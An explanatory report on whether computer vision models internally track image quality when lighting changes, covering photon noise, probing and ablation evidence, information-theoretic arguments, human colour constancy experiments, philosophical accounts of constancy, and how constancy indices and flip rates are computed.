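# Whether vision models represent the quality of their inputs when the lighting changes

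## The question: stable answers, changing light and input quality

A computer vision model takes an image and returns an output such as a label or description. Suppose it receives two photographs of a blue mug on a desk, one taken at noon and the other at dusk. Nearly every pixel differs between them, but the model returns "mug" both times. This is an example of constancy, which means that the answer about a surface or object stays the same and correct when the light on it changes. The dusk photograph is still worse, because it is darker or grainier and has lost detail on the shaded side of the handle. The question is whether anything inside the model represents this difference in quality.

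Tests of constancy mostly score models' answers. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 155 models about colour, size and shape under changed viewing conditions. Average accuracy on the colour questions was about 59%, and overall scores ran from below 20% for small open models to above 90% for the best systems of the time. Sun and colleagues end by asking whether the high scores reflect real invariance to physical change or are only a by-product of wide training data. Answers alone cannot settle that question or the one about the dusk photograph.

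### Light and surface in one number

An illumination shift is a change in the level, colour or direction of the light on a scene while the scene itself stays the same. It alters the image because a camera never records a surface on its own. The illuminant, which is the light falling on the scene, has a certain strength at each wavelength. The surface sends back a share of it, the reflectance, and the sensor adds up what arrives. For a matte surface, *PIE-Net* (2022) gives the value of a pixel as

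I = m(n, l) ∫ ρ(λ) e(λ) f(λ) dλ

where ρ is the reflectance at wavelength λ, e is the spectrum of the illuminant, f is the sensitivity of the camera, and m depends on the angle between the surface and the incoming light. The usual shorthand is that a pixel equals reflectance times illumination. This holds only roughly. A glazed mug has bright highlights that the product does not explain, and *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) adds a separate term for such leftovers.

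A single pixel is ambiguous because its value is the product of the surface's reflectance and the strength of the light. A surface with reflectance 0.8 under a light of strength 50 gives 40, and so does a surface with reflectance 0.4 under a light of strength 100. A model has to use the rest of the picture to tell a pale mug in shade from a grey mug in sun.

Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, contrast two ways a vision system can keep its answers stable when the light changes. According to many theories of human vision, the visual system estimates the illuminant and then compensates for it. The standard practice in computer vision is to vary brightness, contrast and hue at random during training so that the network learns to suppress them. This training isn't designed to produce the internal estimate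 of the light that compensation requires.

### Why dim light costs information

Dim light makes an image darker and also noisier relative to the signal. A model could undo the darkening by scaling the pixel values back up, but this would not remove the noise. Some of the noise arises because photons arrive at random. When a pixel collects S photons on average, the count varies from shot to shot by about √S. *Multitask AET with Orthogonal Tangent Regularity for Dark Object Detection* (2022) includes this variation in its simulation of dark images. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1% of the signal. With 100 photons it is 10%, and with four it is 50%. The camera's circuitry adds read noise, which does not shrink with the light and so is largest relative to the signal in dark images.

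Cameras then amplify the signal they collect. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (Pais, Faccio and colleagues, 2026) models the recorded pixel value as y = gx + b + ε, where x is the number of electrons released by light in the pixel, g is the gain, b is a fixed black level and ε is read noise. A camera's ISO setting controls the gain, and raising it multiplies the signal and its random variation by the same factor. *Low-light Image Restoration with Short- and Long-exposure Raw Pairs* (2020) gives an example in which an exposure 30 times shorter, scaled up to the same brightness, has 30 times the noise variance. For photon noise, if the long exposure collects S photons with variance S, the short one collects S/30 photons with variance S/30. Multiplying the short exposure's values by 30 multiplies their variance by 900, which gives 30S.

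Automatic exposure can brighten a photograph while adding blur or noise, without the user noticing. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes the three settings it adjusts. A slower shutter admits more light but blurs moving objects, a wider aperture keeps less of the scene in focus, and a higher ISO may add noise. A photograph taken at dusk can therefore be as bright as one taken at noon, but with more noise or blur. This makes average brightness a poor guide to how much light there was, and later processing cannot recover signal that the sensor didn't capture.

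Whether a model looks stable also depends on how dark the test images get. Pais and colleagues ran a person detector on real photographs and found that its performance was roughly flat across the available light levels. But fewer than 100 of the 9,650 person instances in the test set averaged below 100 electrons per pixel. The photographs were sliced before the instances were counted, so one person could count more than once. The team then took 500 brightly lit instances and darkened them step by step, with noise that matched the sensor and no increase in gain. Mean average precision, a standard detection score, fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons to 10% or less at 10 electrons, and the detector found no one below 3.5 electrons.

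### Three senses of input quality

"Input quality" covers three different things, and a model could register one of them without the others.

- **Lighting condition** is how bright, dark or coloured the light or exposure was.
- **Signal quality** is how much usable information about the scene survives in the image.
- **Expected error** is how likely a particular model is to be wrong on the image.

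Under a strong, warm lamp, the lighting condition changes a great deal and the blue mug may look almost grey. Signal quality hardly drops, since the outline, handle and texture remain, and a colour correction would recover most of the rest. The effect on expected error depends on the model. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, gave ordinary photographs the colour casts that a camera produces when it misjudges the colour of the light. Six image classifiers of that period lost 10 to 11 percentage points of accuracy, while two models that label every pixel of a scene lost only about 2.5 points of pixel accuracy. The casts were added to finished images in software, so the experiment did not vary the light on the scene.

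Two models can also have different expected errors on the same photographs. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,000 reference images under six lighting conditions. On the automatically exposed shots, a standard ResNet-50 classifier was right 17.6% of the time and the largest DINOv2 model 62.8%. People predict such figures poorly from how a photograph looks. Under three of the lighting conditions, a more robustly trained ResNet-50 reached 64 to 67% on shots that people would call too dark or too bright, but only 20 to 49% on shots taken with automatic or human-oriented camera settings.

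Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, recorded the responses of 75 models to 2.5 million degraded images and computed two scores. The consistency score measures whether a model's output matches its own output on the clean image, and the accuracy score measures whether it matches the truth. A high consistency score does not establish constancy, because a model that outputs "bowl" for the mug at both noon and dusk is consistent but wrong.

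### Kinds of model

Most of the evidence concerns encoders. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a list of numbers, and that list is the embedding. The main families differ in how they learn:

- Supervised classifiers learn from images that people have sorted into categories.
- Self-supervised encoders learn from images without labels. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) compares two: DINOv2, which learns by self-distillation (one copy of the network learns to match the output of another), and ViT-MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image.
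- Contrastive image-text encoders, such as CLIP, learn to place an image close to its own caption and far from other captions.
- Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, usually by feeding an encoder's output into a language model.
- Denoising models, also called diffusion models, learn to remove noise from images and generate or edit pictures by repeating that step. *PI-Light* (2026), which changes the lighting of whole photographs, is an example.

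### Three grades of evidence

The weakest grade is that quality is **decodable**, meaning an outside reader can recover it from the model's internal activity, whether or not the model uses it. The standard tool is the linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. Researchers freeze the model, collect its embeddings for images with known lighting, and train a simple classifier on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the internal activity, W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts, and ŷ is the predicted property. The probe's accuracy needs a baseline. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) probes for camera settings and compares accuracy with chance, which is about 6% for its 16 exposure classes.

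*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a small simulation with two hidden variables and an untrained network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. Any sufficiently rich set of features allows this, so a probe that beats chance does not show that training made the property prominent in the network's features. The pretrained encoders in the same study did have more structure than random features, but probe accuracy did not reveal it.

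The next grade is a readout that is **general across scenes**. Photographs taken at dusk tend to contain headlights and lit windows, and a probe for dim light may have learned to detect those instead. To guard against this, researchers need to check that the probe works on scenes absent from its training, and that its output changes when the light changes but the scene does not. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, show how a probe can fail the second kind of check. They studied a robot-control model that receives camera images and a written instruction, and they probed it for how much of the task remained. Their first probe was very accurate (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). But when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction, so that the robot was no longer making progress on the stated task, the probe's output barely changed.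 A probe trained on such swaps did respond to them, but its R² on ordinary data dropped to 0.33.

The strongest grade is that the quantity is **used by the model**. Showing this requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers remove part of the network and measure the change in performance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this procedure for attention heads, the units that pass information between positions in the input. Researchers can also shift the internal quantity and check whether the output shifts to match. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried this by pushing the progress signal forward at the first layer. Readouts at later layers did not move, and the robot's actions came no closer to those of a later moment in the task. They conclude that progress is decodable but does not steer the model. However, they made the push with the probe that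 had failed the instruction swap, so another direction in the same activity might still have an effect.

Null results from ablation need similar care. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later components can partly compensate for a missing attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. A small drop in performance may mean that the ablated component contributed little or that the rest of the network compensated for its loss.

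Philosophers also require, for their own reasons, that a system use the information it represents. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that information which never reaches the rest of a system plays no role in explaining behaviour, however easily an outsider can decode it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a representation: it carries information about a property, the model uses that information, and the representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition. A model would misrepresent the light if an internal quantity indicated "well lit" for a dark scene because the camera had raised the ISO, and the model then acted on that quantity.

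A model tracks input quality when all three grades hold. An internal quantity must follow input quality while the scene is held fixed, do so on new scenes, and affect what the model does. Any claim of tracking also has to specify which sense of quality is meant, because a quantity that follows the colour of the lamp may carry no information about the chance of error.

### Four possible cases

There are four possible cases, depending on whether the model's answer stays the same and whether the model tracks the quality of its input. In each example, the model has labelled the mug correctly at noon and is then given the dusk photograph.

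| | Quality tracked | Quality not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer stable** | The model outputs "mug". An internal quantity has followed the loss of signal and lowers the model's confidence. | The model outputs "mug" from the outline alone. Nothing that follows the loss of signal affects its output. |
| **Answer not stable** | The model outputs "bowl", but an internal quantity has followed the loss of signal and lowers its confidence. | The model outputs "bowl" as confidently as it output "mug" at noon. |

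Measures of constancy, such as the constancy index (1 when the effect of the light is fully discounted, 0 when it is not discounted at all), distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. A change in the model's internal representations does not identify the column either. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a study of vision-language models under alterations such as overlaid text, reports cases where the embedding moves substantially but the answer stays the same. Such movement may reflect any difference between the two pictures, and the model's later computation may not depend on it.

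## What theory allows: constancy with and without a record of quality

A vision system can give the same correct answer in bright and dim light without keeping any record of the light. For example, suppose two matte patches have reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2. In bright light, a sensor collects an average of 80 photons from the pale patch and 20 from the dark one. In light a tenth as strong, it collects an average of 8 and 2. Dividing the first count by the second gives 4 in both cases, which is the correct ratio of the reflectances, but the light level can't be recovered from that ratio.

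Photon noise scatters the real counts around these averages. For a count that averages N, the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of about 1/√N. The variances of the two logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the log ratio is

√(1/80 + 1/20) = 0.25 in bright light

√(1/8 + 1/2) ≈ 0.79 in dim light

The measured ratio has a one-standard-deviation range of about 3.1 to 5.1 in bright light and about 1.8 to 8.8 in dim light. The approximation is rough for photon counts this small. In about 14% of dim shots, the dark patch yields no photons, so the ratio is undefined.

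If the rule only has to pick out the paler patch, it almost never fails in bright light. In dim light, the pale patch yields no more photons than the dark one in about 3% of shots. The typical answer is the same in both, so the ratio alone doesn't indicate that input quality has fallen in all three senses, with weaker light, less surviving information and more frequent errors.

Human vision seems to rely on ratios of this kind. *Color Constancy* (Foster, 2011), a review, reports simulations of the cones, the three classes of light-sensitive cell behind colour vision. When the daylight changed, the ratio of a cone class's responses to two surfaces stayed constant to within 4%. In an experiment, Nascimento and Foster simulated patterns of coloured patches on a monitor and showed observers two versions of each change of light. One was natural, with the small drift in the ratios. In the other,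 they corrected the image to keep the ratios exactly constant, which would almost never happen in nature. Observers systematically picked the corrected version as the natural one.

### Three routes to constancy

Computing ratios is one of three routes to constancy, and each leaves something different inside a model.

A model can **estimate the illuminant and correct for it**, but it needs an assumption to separate the light from the reflectance. A common one is the "gray-world" assumption, that the average reflectance of a scene is known and neutral. If a model assumes an average of 0.5, the two patches' mean count of 50 in the bright scene implies a light of strength 100, and their mean of 5 in the dim scene implies a strength of 10. Dividing the counts by these strengths gives reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2 in both scenes. Other methods assume that the brightest surface is white, or take the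 colour of the light from a shiny highlight. Foster shows a natural scene in which the average colour and a bright matte area both give biased estimates, while a highlight on a wet surface gives a good one.

In 1986, Maloney and Wandell worked out when a system can recover surface reflectances and the illuminant exactly. They described each reflectance as a weighted sum of n basic spectra and each illuminant as a weighted sum of m. Exact recovery is possible if the system has more than n types of receptor and the scene has more than m surfaces. People have three types of cone and ordinary cameras have three colour channels, but real surfaces need at least three basic spectra and usually more, so the first condition rarely holds for either.

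This route creates a record of the lighting condition, although later layers may drop it after the correction. The record can also be wrong. For example, patches with reflectances 0.08 and 0.02 in light of strength 100 also give 8 and 2 photons, but the gray-world model would estimate a dim light and reflectances of 0.8 and 0.2. Even a correct estimate of the light does not measure the noise in the image, which also depends on the exposure, the camera and the surfaces.

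The ratio rule instead computes quantities in which the light cancels. According to Foster, this kind of constancy requires no estimate of the illuminant, even an implicit one. But the ratios show only how surfaces relate to each other, since a ratio of 4 fits reflectances of 0.4 and 0.1 as well as 0.8 and 0.2. These relations can be enough to recognise things. Funt and Finlayson described coloured patterns by histograms of their ratios, and in simulations they identified almost all of a large test set after narrowing the range of wavelengths to which each channel responded.

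The strength of the light does not change the average ratio, but noise makes the individual ratios scatter around it. A model cannot measure this scatter from a single ratio. It could measure it from many ratios computed across one plain surface, because those should all be close to 1. A ratio-based model therefore has a record of signal quality only if some later step compares the ratios.

The remaining route is to discard the features that lighting affects. A model can recognise the blue mug from its outline and handle and ignore brightness and colour. Training with random changes of brightness and hue pushes networks towards this. A model that discards brightness and colour completely keeps no record of either, so it can no longer answer questions about the mug's colour. The outline may still carry traces of signal quality, because blur and noise degrade edges too.

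These routes describe how a model arrives at its answer, but they may not describe all of its internal activity. A network could compute ratios in some units and represent raw brightness in others. The photon example proves that constancy does not require a record of quality, but a model with good constancy may still have one.

### Why a well-calibrated model must preserve its uncertainty

The best argument on the other side comes from probability theory. Let X be the image, Y the true answer and Z the model's embedding of the image. The embedding is *sufficient* for Y if

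p(Y | Z) = p(Y | X)

which means that the embedding supports exactly the same probabilities for each answer as the image does. Those probabilities include how certain the best answer is. Two images that support different degrees of certainty therefore cannot share an embedding. If the dusk photograph leaves more doubt about the mug than the noon photograph, a sufficient embedding must preserve that difference.

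By this standard, the ratio rule discards too much information. Suppose someone has to state the probability that the first patch is more than twice as reflective as the second, given a measured ratio of 4. If every log ratio was equally likely beforehand, the approximation above gives 99.7% for counts of 80 and 20, but only 81% for counts of 8 and 2. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the ratio and the total count (100 or 10) together are enough to calculate the probability.

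The argument is valid, but it establishes a record of expected error, not of the lighting condition. The formula for the standard deviation uses only the two counts, so counts of 8 and 2 give the same uncertainty about the ratio whether they come from ordinary patches in dim light or very dark patches in bright light. A model could have the right confidence in both cases and still be unable to tell them apart. Conversely, a coloured lamp can change the light a great deal without making the answer any less certain. Low confidence also has causes unrelated to light, such as a book that hides half of the mug.

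How much a model has to preserve also depends on the question. If the outline makes the label "mug" 99.9% certain at both noon and dusk, an embedding sufficient for that label can be identical for both photographs. A question about the mug's exact shade of blue would require the embedding to keep more information.

The argument also applies only to models whose probabilities are right. A classifier can reach the highest possible accuracy by ranking the correct answer first, whatever its confidence. Calibration is a stricter standard, which requires that 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence be correct. The argument needs a model that is calibrated within each lighting condition, not just on average. Suppose half of the test images are bright and half are dim, and the model correctly picks the paler patch almost 100% of the time in bright light and 97% in dim light. If it gives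 every answer a confidence of about 98%, it is calibrated over the whole set but has no record of quality.

Ordinary training pushes models somewhat toward that standard, because the usual loss for classifiers, log loss, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But this applies only to the kinds of image in the training data, which may include few dark photographs, so only measurement can establish whether a given model's confidence is right in poor light.

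### What compression removes

Information theory offers a reason to expect the opposite, that a good model discards the light. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the *information bottleneck* in 1999. It describes the ideal embedding as one that keeps as much information as possible about the answer and as little as possible about everything else in the input. Formally, it minimises

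I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

where I(A; B), the mutual information, measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and β sets how much the answer matters relative to compression.

Let N be a nuisance factor, which is something that affects the image but is statistically independent of the answer. The light is a nuisance if mugs and bowls are equally common in bright and dim photographs. The model computes Z from the image alone, so Z cannot contain more information about the answer and the light together than it contains about the image. Because the answer and the light are independent, their separate contributions add up to no more than that joint amount. This gives

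I(Z; N) ≤ I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto developed this argument for deep networks. Once an embedding contains everything the image can reveal about the answer, I(Z; Y) is at its maximum, and each further reduction in I(X; Z) lowers the limit on how much information about the light the embedding can contain.

This is compatible with the argument from sufficiency. The most compressed embedding that is still sufficient keeps only the probabilities of the answers, so it discards information about the light except where the light affects certainty. In the photon example, it has to keep the total count because the count determines the uncertainty. Since the total tends to be higher in brighter light, the embedding still carries some information about the light.

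Real networks often keep much more than this, for several reasons:

- **Training rarely rewards compression.** The usual loss depends only on the output and has no term for I(X; Z). A wide network can carry brightness through many layers at no cost, as long as brightness does not spoil the answer.
- **Light often helps with the answer.** Photographs of owls and street lamps tend to be dark. In such data the light is not independent of the label, so the inequality does not apply and brightness is useful evidence.
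- **Many encoders have no single task.** ViT-MAE has to predict how bright the hidden patches are, and some of the captions that CLIP learns from mention sunsets or candlelight. For these models the light is part of what they learn to predict.
- **Networks can shrink information without losing it.** A network without internal noise can squeeze a difference in brightness into a tiny difference between activations. A linear probe that rescales the activations may still recover it.

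Training with random changes of brightness discourages a model from encoding the light, because brightness then doesn't help predict the label. But earlier layers can still encode the light if later layers remove its effect on the output.

### People judge surfaces better than lamps

Human colour vision has good constancy even though people don't know the light well, at least as they report it. One theory is that people estimate the illuminant and compensate for it. In *Sensory, computational and cognitive components of human colour constancy*, Smithson (2005) separates the question of what information about the light a scene makes available from the question of what information the visual system uses.

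Granzier, Brenner and Smeets (2009), in *Can illumination estimates provide the basis for color constancy?*, tested whether people judge the light well enough to explain their colour constancy. They lit a three-dimensional scene with lamps of four different colours. People were very poor at judging the lamp's colour from the light the scene reflected, but much better at judging the colour of a surface in the scene. Their surface judgments reached 0.84 on a scale similar to the constancy index. Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner (2026), in *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model*, compare people with a neural network trained for colour constancy. They treat the difference between judging lights and judging surfaces as well established, citing Smithson, Granzier and colleagues, and a 2015 study by Radonjić and colleagues. They conclude that an accurate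 estimate of the illuminant is neither necessary nor sufficient for human-like constancy.

Rutherford and Brainard (2002) tested the theory more directly, using shades of grey. Observers looked into two chambers and adjusted the light in one until it appeared to match the light in the other. They then adjusted a patch in one chamber until it looked as pale as a patch in the other. If people judge a surface by discounting the light they perceive, two patches that look equally pale under light that looks equally strong should send equal amounts of light to the eye. The matched patches sent different amounts. In a second experiment, changing the area immediately around a patch changed how pale the patch looked but not how strong the light looked.

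Granzier and colleagues conclude that constancy must rest on relationships that the light does not affect, but poor explicit judgments of the light do not establish this on their own, because people could still have an internal estimate that they cannot report. An experiment that Foster describes tests for such an estimate more directly. Observers matched colours in patterns of 49 patches and of only two, neither of them grey. With two patches, neither the average colour nor the brighter patch is a reliable guide to the light, yet the mean constancy index was 0.72, compared with 0.73 for 49 patches. Foster considers the illuminant-estimation theory unlikely to be correct.

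Newer evidence makes the separation less clear. In *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy in simultaneous identification*, Virtanen, Olkkonen and Saarela (2025) showed nine observers pairs of computer-rendered scenes. The observers identified whether the light had shifted towards yellow, towards blue or not at all, and separately made the same judgement about the central object. The researchers matched the two kinds of shift so that they could cancel exactly in the light coming from the object, so in principle nobody could judge the object correctly without taking the light into account. When observers misidentified the change in the light, they still identified the change in the object about half of the time, compared with a third expected from guessing.

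The two judgments were not independent, however, because observers often mistook a change in the light for a change in the object. They were also better at identifying changes in the light than changes in the object, the reverse of what Granzier and colleagues found. Virtanen and colleagues attribute this to their design, in which a change in the light was visible in the background alone, while a change in the object required a comparison with the background. They also accept that the visual system may estimate the light implicitly, so their results count only against the idea that constancy depends on being able to name the change in the light.

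People can also fail to use an image's information about the light, much as a model may leave decodable information unused. Granzier and Valsecchi (2014), in *Variations in daylight as a contextual cue for estimating season*, showed people calibrated photographs of one city scene, taken throughout a year. They could tell midday from sunrise and sunset, but not morning from afternoon, even when they compared several photographs from the same day. An ideal observer that knew how daylight varies could have done better than chance using only the average colour of each picture. The people said they looked at the shadows instead, which are unreliable unless one knows which way the scene faces.

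All of these experiments concern the lighting condition, meaning the colour or strength of the light. None asked people how reliable their judgments of the surface were. A person might misjudge the light and still recognise that their judgment of a colour seen at dusk is uncertain.

### What philosophers mean by constancy

Whether the ratio rule has constancy depends on the definition of constancy. *Perceptual constancy* describes the textbook view that constancy is simply stability in the perceptual response, a standard the ratio rule easily meets.

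In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argues that constancy marks the difference between perceiving the world and merely being sensitive to stimulation. A cell that fires more in brighter light is only sensitive, whereas a perceiver can pick out the same property of an object while the stimulation varies, and its perceptual state can be accurate or inaccurate about that property. Burge's criterion concerns properties of the object, such as its colour or shape. It does not require the perceiver to represent how good the viewing conditions are, so a system could meet it with no record of input quality.

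Buccella and Chemero (2022), in *Reconsidering perceptual constancy*, argue against the traditional definition of constancies as capacities to perceive properties that belong to an object independently of perceiver and context. On Buccella's alternative, what stays constant is a relation. In the photon example, the traditional definition requires a system with constancy to recover the reflectance of 0.8. On a relational view, the system can perceive the ratio of 4 as unchanging, and it needs neither the reflectance nor the light to do so.

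Sun and colleagues apply a related idea, "minimal constancy", to vision-language models. The term refers to stability that comes from accumulated regularities in what a system has perceived, without explicit reasoning about context. They credit the idea to Bradley (2008), to Buccella, in *The problem of perceptual invariance* (2021), and to Buccella and Chemero. Sun and colleagues think shape constancy in models is of this minimal kind, while colour constancy needs wider context, including an estimate of the illumination. The evidence on human vision gives reason to doubt the claim about colour, since ratios between surfaces can support a good deal of colour constancy without such an estimate.

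*Colour Vision and Seeing Colours* defends a more demanding account, in which colour constancy is the ability to discriminate both the reflectance of surfaces and the wavelengths of the surrounding light. By that definition, a model that computes only ratios lacks colour constancy, however stable its answers are. The definition requires a model to register the lighting condition, but not signal quality or its own chance of error.

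Everyday experience gives this account some support. Mizrahi (2022) discusses Jonathan Cohen's observation that when the light on a surface changes, the surface looks the same colour in one sense and obviously different in another. Foster describes an experiment by Reeves, Amano and Foster in which the same people could report either a stable surface or a changed appearance, depending on the question. Their constancy index averaged 0.76 when they judged whether the material had changed, but only 0.34 when they rated whether the hue and saturation looked the same.

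## How constancy is measured

To score constancy, researchers compare a model's answer about a surface with the correct answer and with the answer it would give if it did not correct for the light. When the answers are colours, the comparison needs a unit of colour difference.

### Colour difference

Most studies use CIELAB, a colour space whose designers tried to make equal distances look like equal differences. Each colour has three coordinates: L* for lightness, a* for the range from green to red, and b* for the range from blue to yellow. The difference between two colours, ΔE, is the straight-line distance between them:

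ΔE = √((ΔL*)² + (Δa*)² + (Δb*)²)

Two equally light colours that differ by 6 in a* and 8 in b* are therefore 10 apart. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024) write in *Color constancy in real-world settings* that, as a first approximation, a ΔE of 1 is the smallest difference people can notice. For the colours in their study, about 5 ΔE separated neighbouring chips in the Munsell collection, a standard set of 1,600 colour samples in roughly even steps. The formula above dates from 1976, and a later one, ΔE2000, corrects some of its mismatches with human judgments.

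Models can misjudge colour differences even when the light does not change. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models by showing them three patches and asking which of two pairs differed more. The two differences were always at least 4 units of ΔE2000 apart. GPT-5.4 was right in 92% of 24 trials and four Qwen3-VL models in 75 to 79%, where guessing gives 50%. Some errors in constancy tests may therefore not be caused by the change in light.

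### Two forms of the constancy index

The first form of the constancy index compares the model's error with the change that the light caused:

index = 1 − error / shift

In *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020) measured constancy as 1 − error/shift for networks that had to identify which of the 1,600 Munsell chips matched an object's surface. The error is the colour difference between the chosen chip and the correct one. The shift is how far the test light moves the correct chip's colour from its position under standard daylight. Their four test lights were each 10 ΔE from grey. With a shift of 10, an error of 1.7 gives 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, and an error of 12 gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

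A negative value means the error is larger than the shift. Failing to correct for the light would produce an error of 10 and an index of 0, so an error of 12 must have a different or additional cause.

The second form measures where the chosen colour lies on the line from the "no correction" colour (0%) to the "full correction" colour (100%). A value above 100% means the model or person overcorrected, for example by treating a yellow light as yellower than it was. A negative value means the choice lies on the far side of the "no correction" colour.

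The two forms can give different results. In this table, the "no correction" colour is at 0 on the line and the "full correction" colour is at 10, so the shift is 10.

| Chosen colour | Error | 1 − error / shift | Position on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| At 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 80% |
| At 12 | 2 | 0.8 | 120% |
| At 0 | 10 | 0.0 | 0% |
| At −2 | 12 | −0.2 | −20% |
| Level with 10, but 5 to one side of the line | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |

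In the first form, every error lowers the score, whatever its direction. Someone who chooses 8 half of the time and 12 the other half is right on average but scores only 0.8. The second form gives that person 100% on average, which is why Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj prefer it. However, it also allows overcorrection and undercorrection to cancel out, and it does not count sideways errors.

An experiment by Gegenfurtner and colleagues illustrates the difference. Sixteen people each brought in a familiar object, such as a scarf or a candle, which the experimenter then took away. Working from memory, they picked the Munsell chip they thought matched its colour, in rooms lit by daylight, either unfiltered or through one of four coloured filters. Their mean score on the second form was 93.9%, but their choices were on average 5.5 ΔE from the correct colour. The researchers attribute most of this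 remaining error to the limits of colour memory.

Both forms also depend on the size of the shift. An error of 5 gives a score of 0.5 when the light shifts the colour by 10, but 0.8 when the shift is 25. Scores from experiments with different lights are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report the errors in ΔE. The shift itself can be hard to measure. In *The effect of background and illumination on color identification*, a study with real painted cubes, the top of each cube reflected more light than its sides, so the researchers had to assume which part people looked at.

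### The Brunswik ratio for lightness

The second form is known as the Brunswik ratio, and researchers also use it for lightness, meaning how pale or dark a surface looks. A typical task asks an observer to adjust one grey patch until it matches another patch under a different light. The ratio is

(m − u) / (r − u)

where r is the correct reflectance, m is the reflectance the observer chooses, and u is the reflectance that would send the same amount of light to the eye as the other patch does.

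Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.4 and the adjustable patch is under light four times as strong. An observer who matched only the light reaching the eye would choose a reflectance of 0.1. If the observer chooses 0.2, the Brunswik ratio is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1), or about 0.33. In *The Reality of a Head-Mounted Display (HMD) Environment Tested via Lightness Perception*, people matching greys in a virtual room had average ratios between 0.74 and 0.85, with no significant difference between the lighting conditions.

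*Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (Flachot, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used the Thouless ratio, which replaces each reflectance with its logarithm because perceived lightness rises more slowly as reflectance increases. The same choice of 0.2 then scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. Two published scores may therefore differ only because they were calculated with different formulas.

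### The object-selection task

Outside a laboratory, people rarely adjust the colour of a patch, but they often pick out an object from several others. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues built their comparison of people and a network on a virtual-reality task of this kind. Participants memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. They then spent a minute under one of five lights (neutral, blue, yellow, green or red) and chose the lizard that matched the original from five competitors:

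- The "full correction" lizard had the same reflectance as the original and counted as 100%.
- The "no correction" lizard sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light, and counted as 0%.
- Two lizards had colours evenly spaced between these.
- The last lizard lay beyond the "full correction" colour, for people who overcorrect.

Each participant made 30 choices under each light. A statistical model converted these choices into a position on the line, so a participant's score could fall between two lizards.

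The network could not take this test directly, because its output is not a choice but an image that gives the estimated surface colour at every pixel. The researchers derived a choice from it in four steps:

1. They rendered each of the five lizards at every location in the scene and ran the network on the images.
2. They cut the lizard out of each output and averaged its colour over all locations, which gave one colour per lizard.
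3. They projected these five colours onto the line between "no correction" and "full correction".
4. They took the two lizards whose projected colours were closest to the original grey, and interpolated between the true colours of those two lizards.

Suppose the light is yellow and the network corrects for only part of it. It outputs a yellowish colour, 30 points past grey on the line, for the truly grey lizard at 100%. For the slightly bluish lizard at 67%, it outputs a colour 10 points short of grey. The lizard it would show as exactly grey is therefore a quarter of the way from 67% to 100%, so the network scores 75%.

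This method becomes unreliable when the network outputs nearly the same colour for all five lizards. Tiny differences then determine which two are closest to grey, and Heidari-Gorji and colleagues report that this made some of their scores misleadingly high or low.

Training can push a network to make every colour too dull. Most pixels in natural images are close to grey, so dull outputs can still give a low average error. The researchers countered this by giving errors on vivid colours more weight during training.

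### Accuracy loss and flip rate

Many studies of vision models use simpler measures. **Accuracy loss** is the model's accuracy under the reference light minus its accuracy under the changed light. **Flip rate** is the share of scenes for which the model's answer changes when the light does.

Accuracy loss and flip rate do not determine each other. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 objects correctly in bright light and 70 in dim light. Its accuracy loss is 10 points, but its flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. The flip rate is 10% if 10 correct answers become wrong and nothing else changes, and 50% if 30 correct answers become wrong and all 20 wrong answers become correct.

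A model can also have a low flip rate because it gives the same answer for every surface. A model that always answers "grey" has a flip rate of zero and loses no accuracy when the lighting changes, but if a test contains eleven colours in equal numbers, it is right only 9% of the time under every light. Stability therefore has to be scored together with the ability to tell surfaces apart.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they rendered eight colour patches under five lights and asked the models to name each colour using eleven basic terms. Their raw constancy score, the share of a patch's renderings that received its most common name, ranged from 0.68 to 0.85. One small model scored 0.78 partly by answering "brown" for nearly every warm-toned patch.

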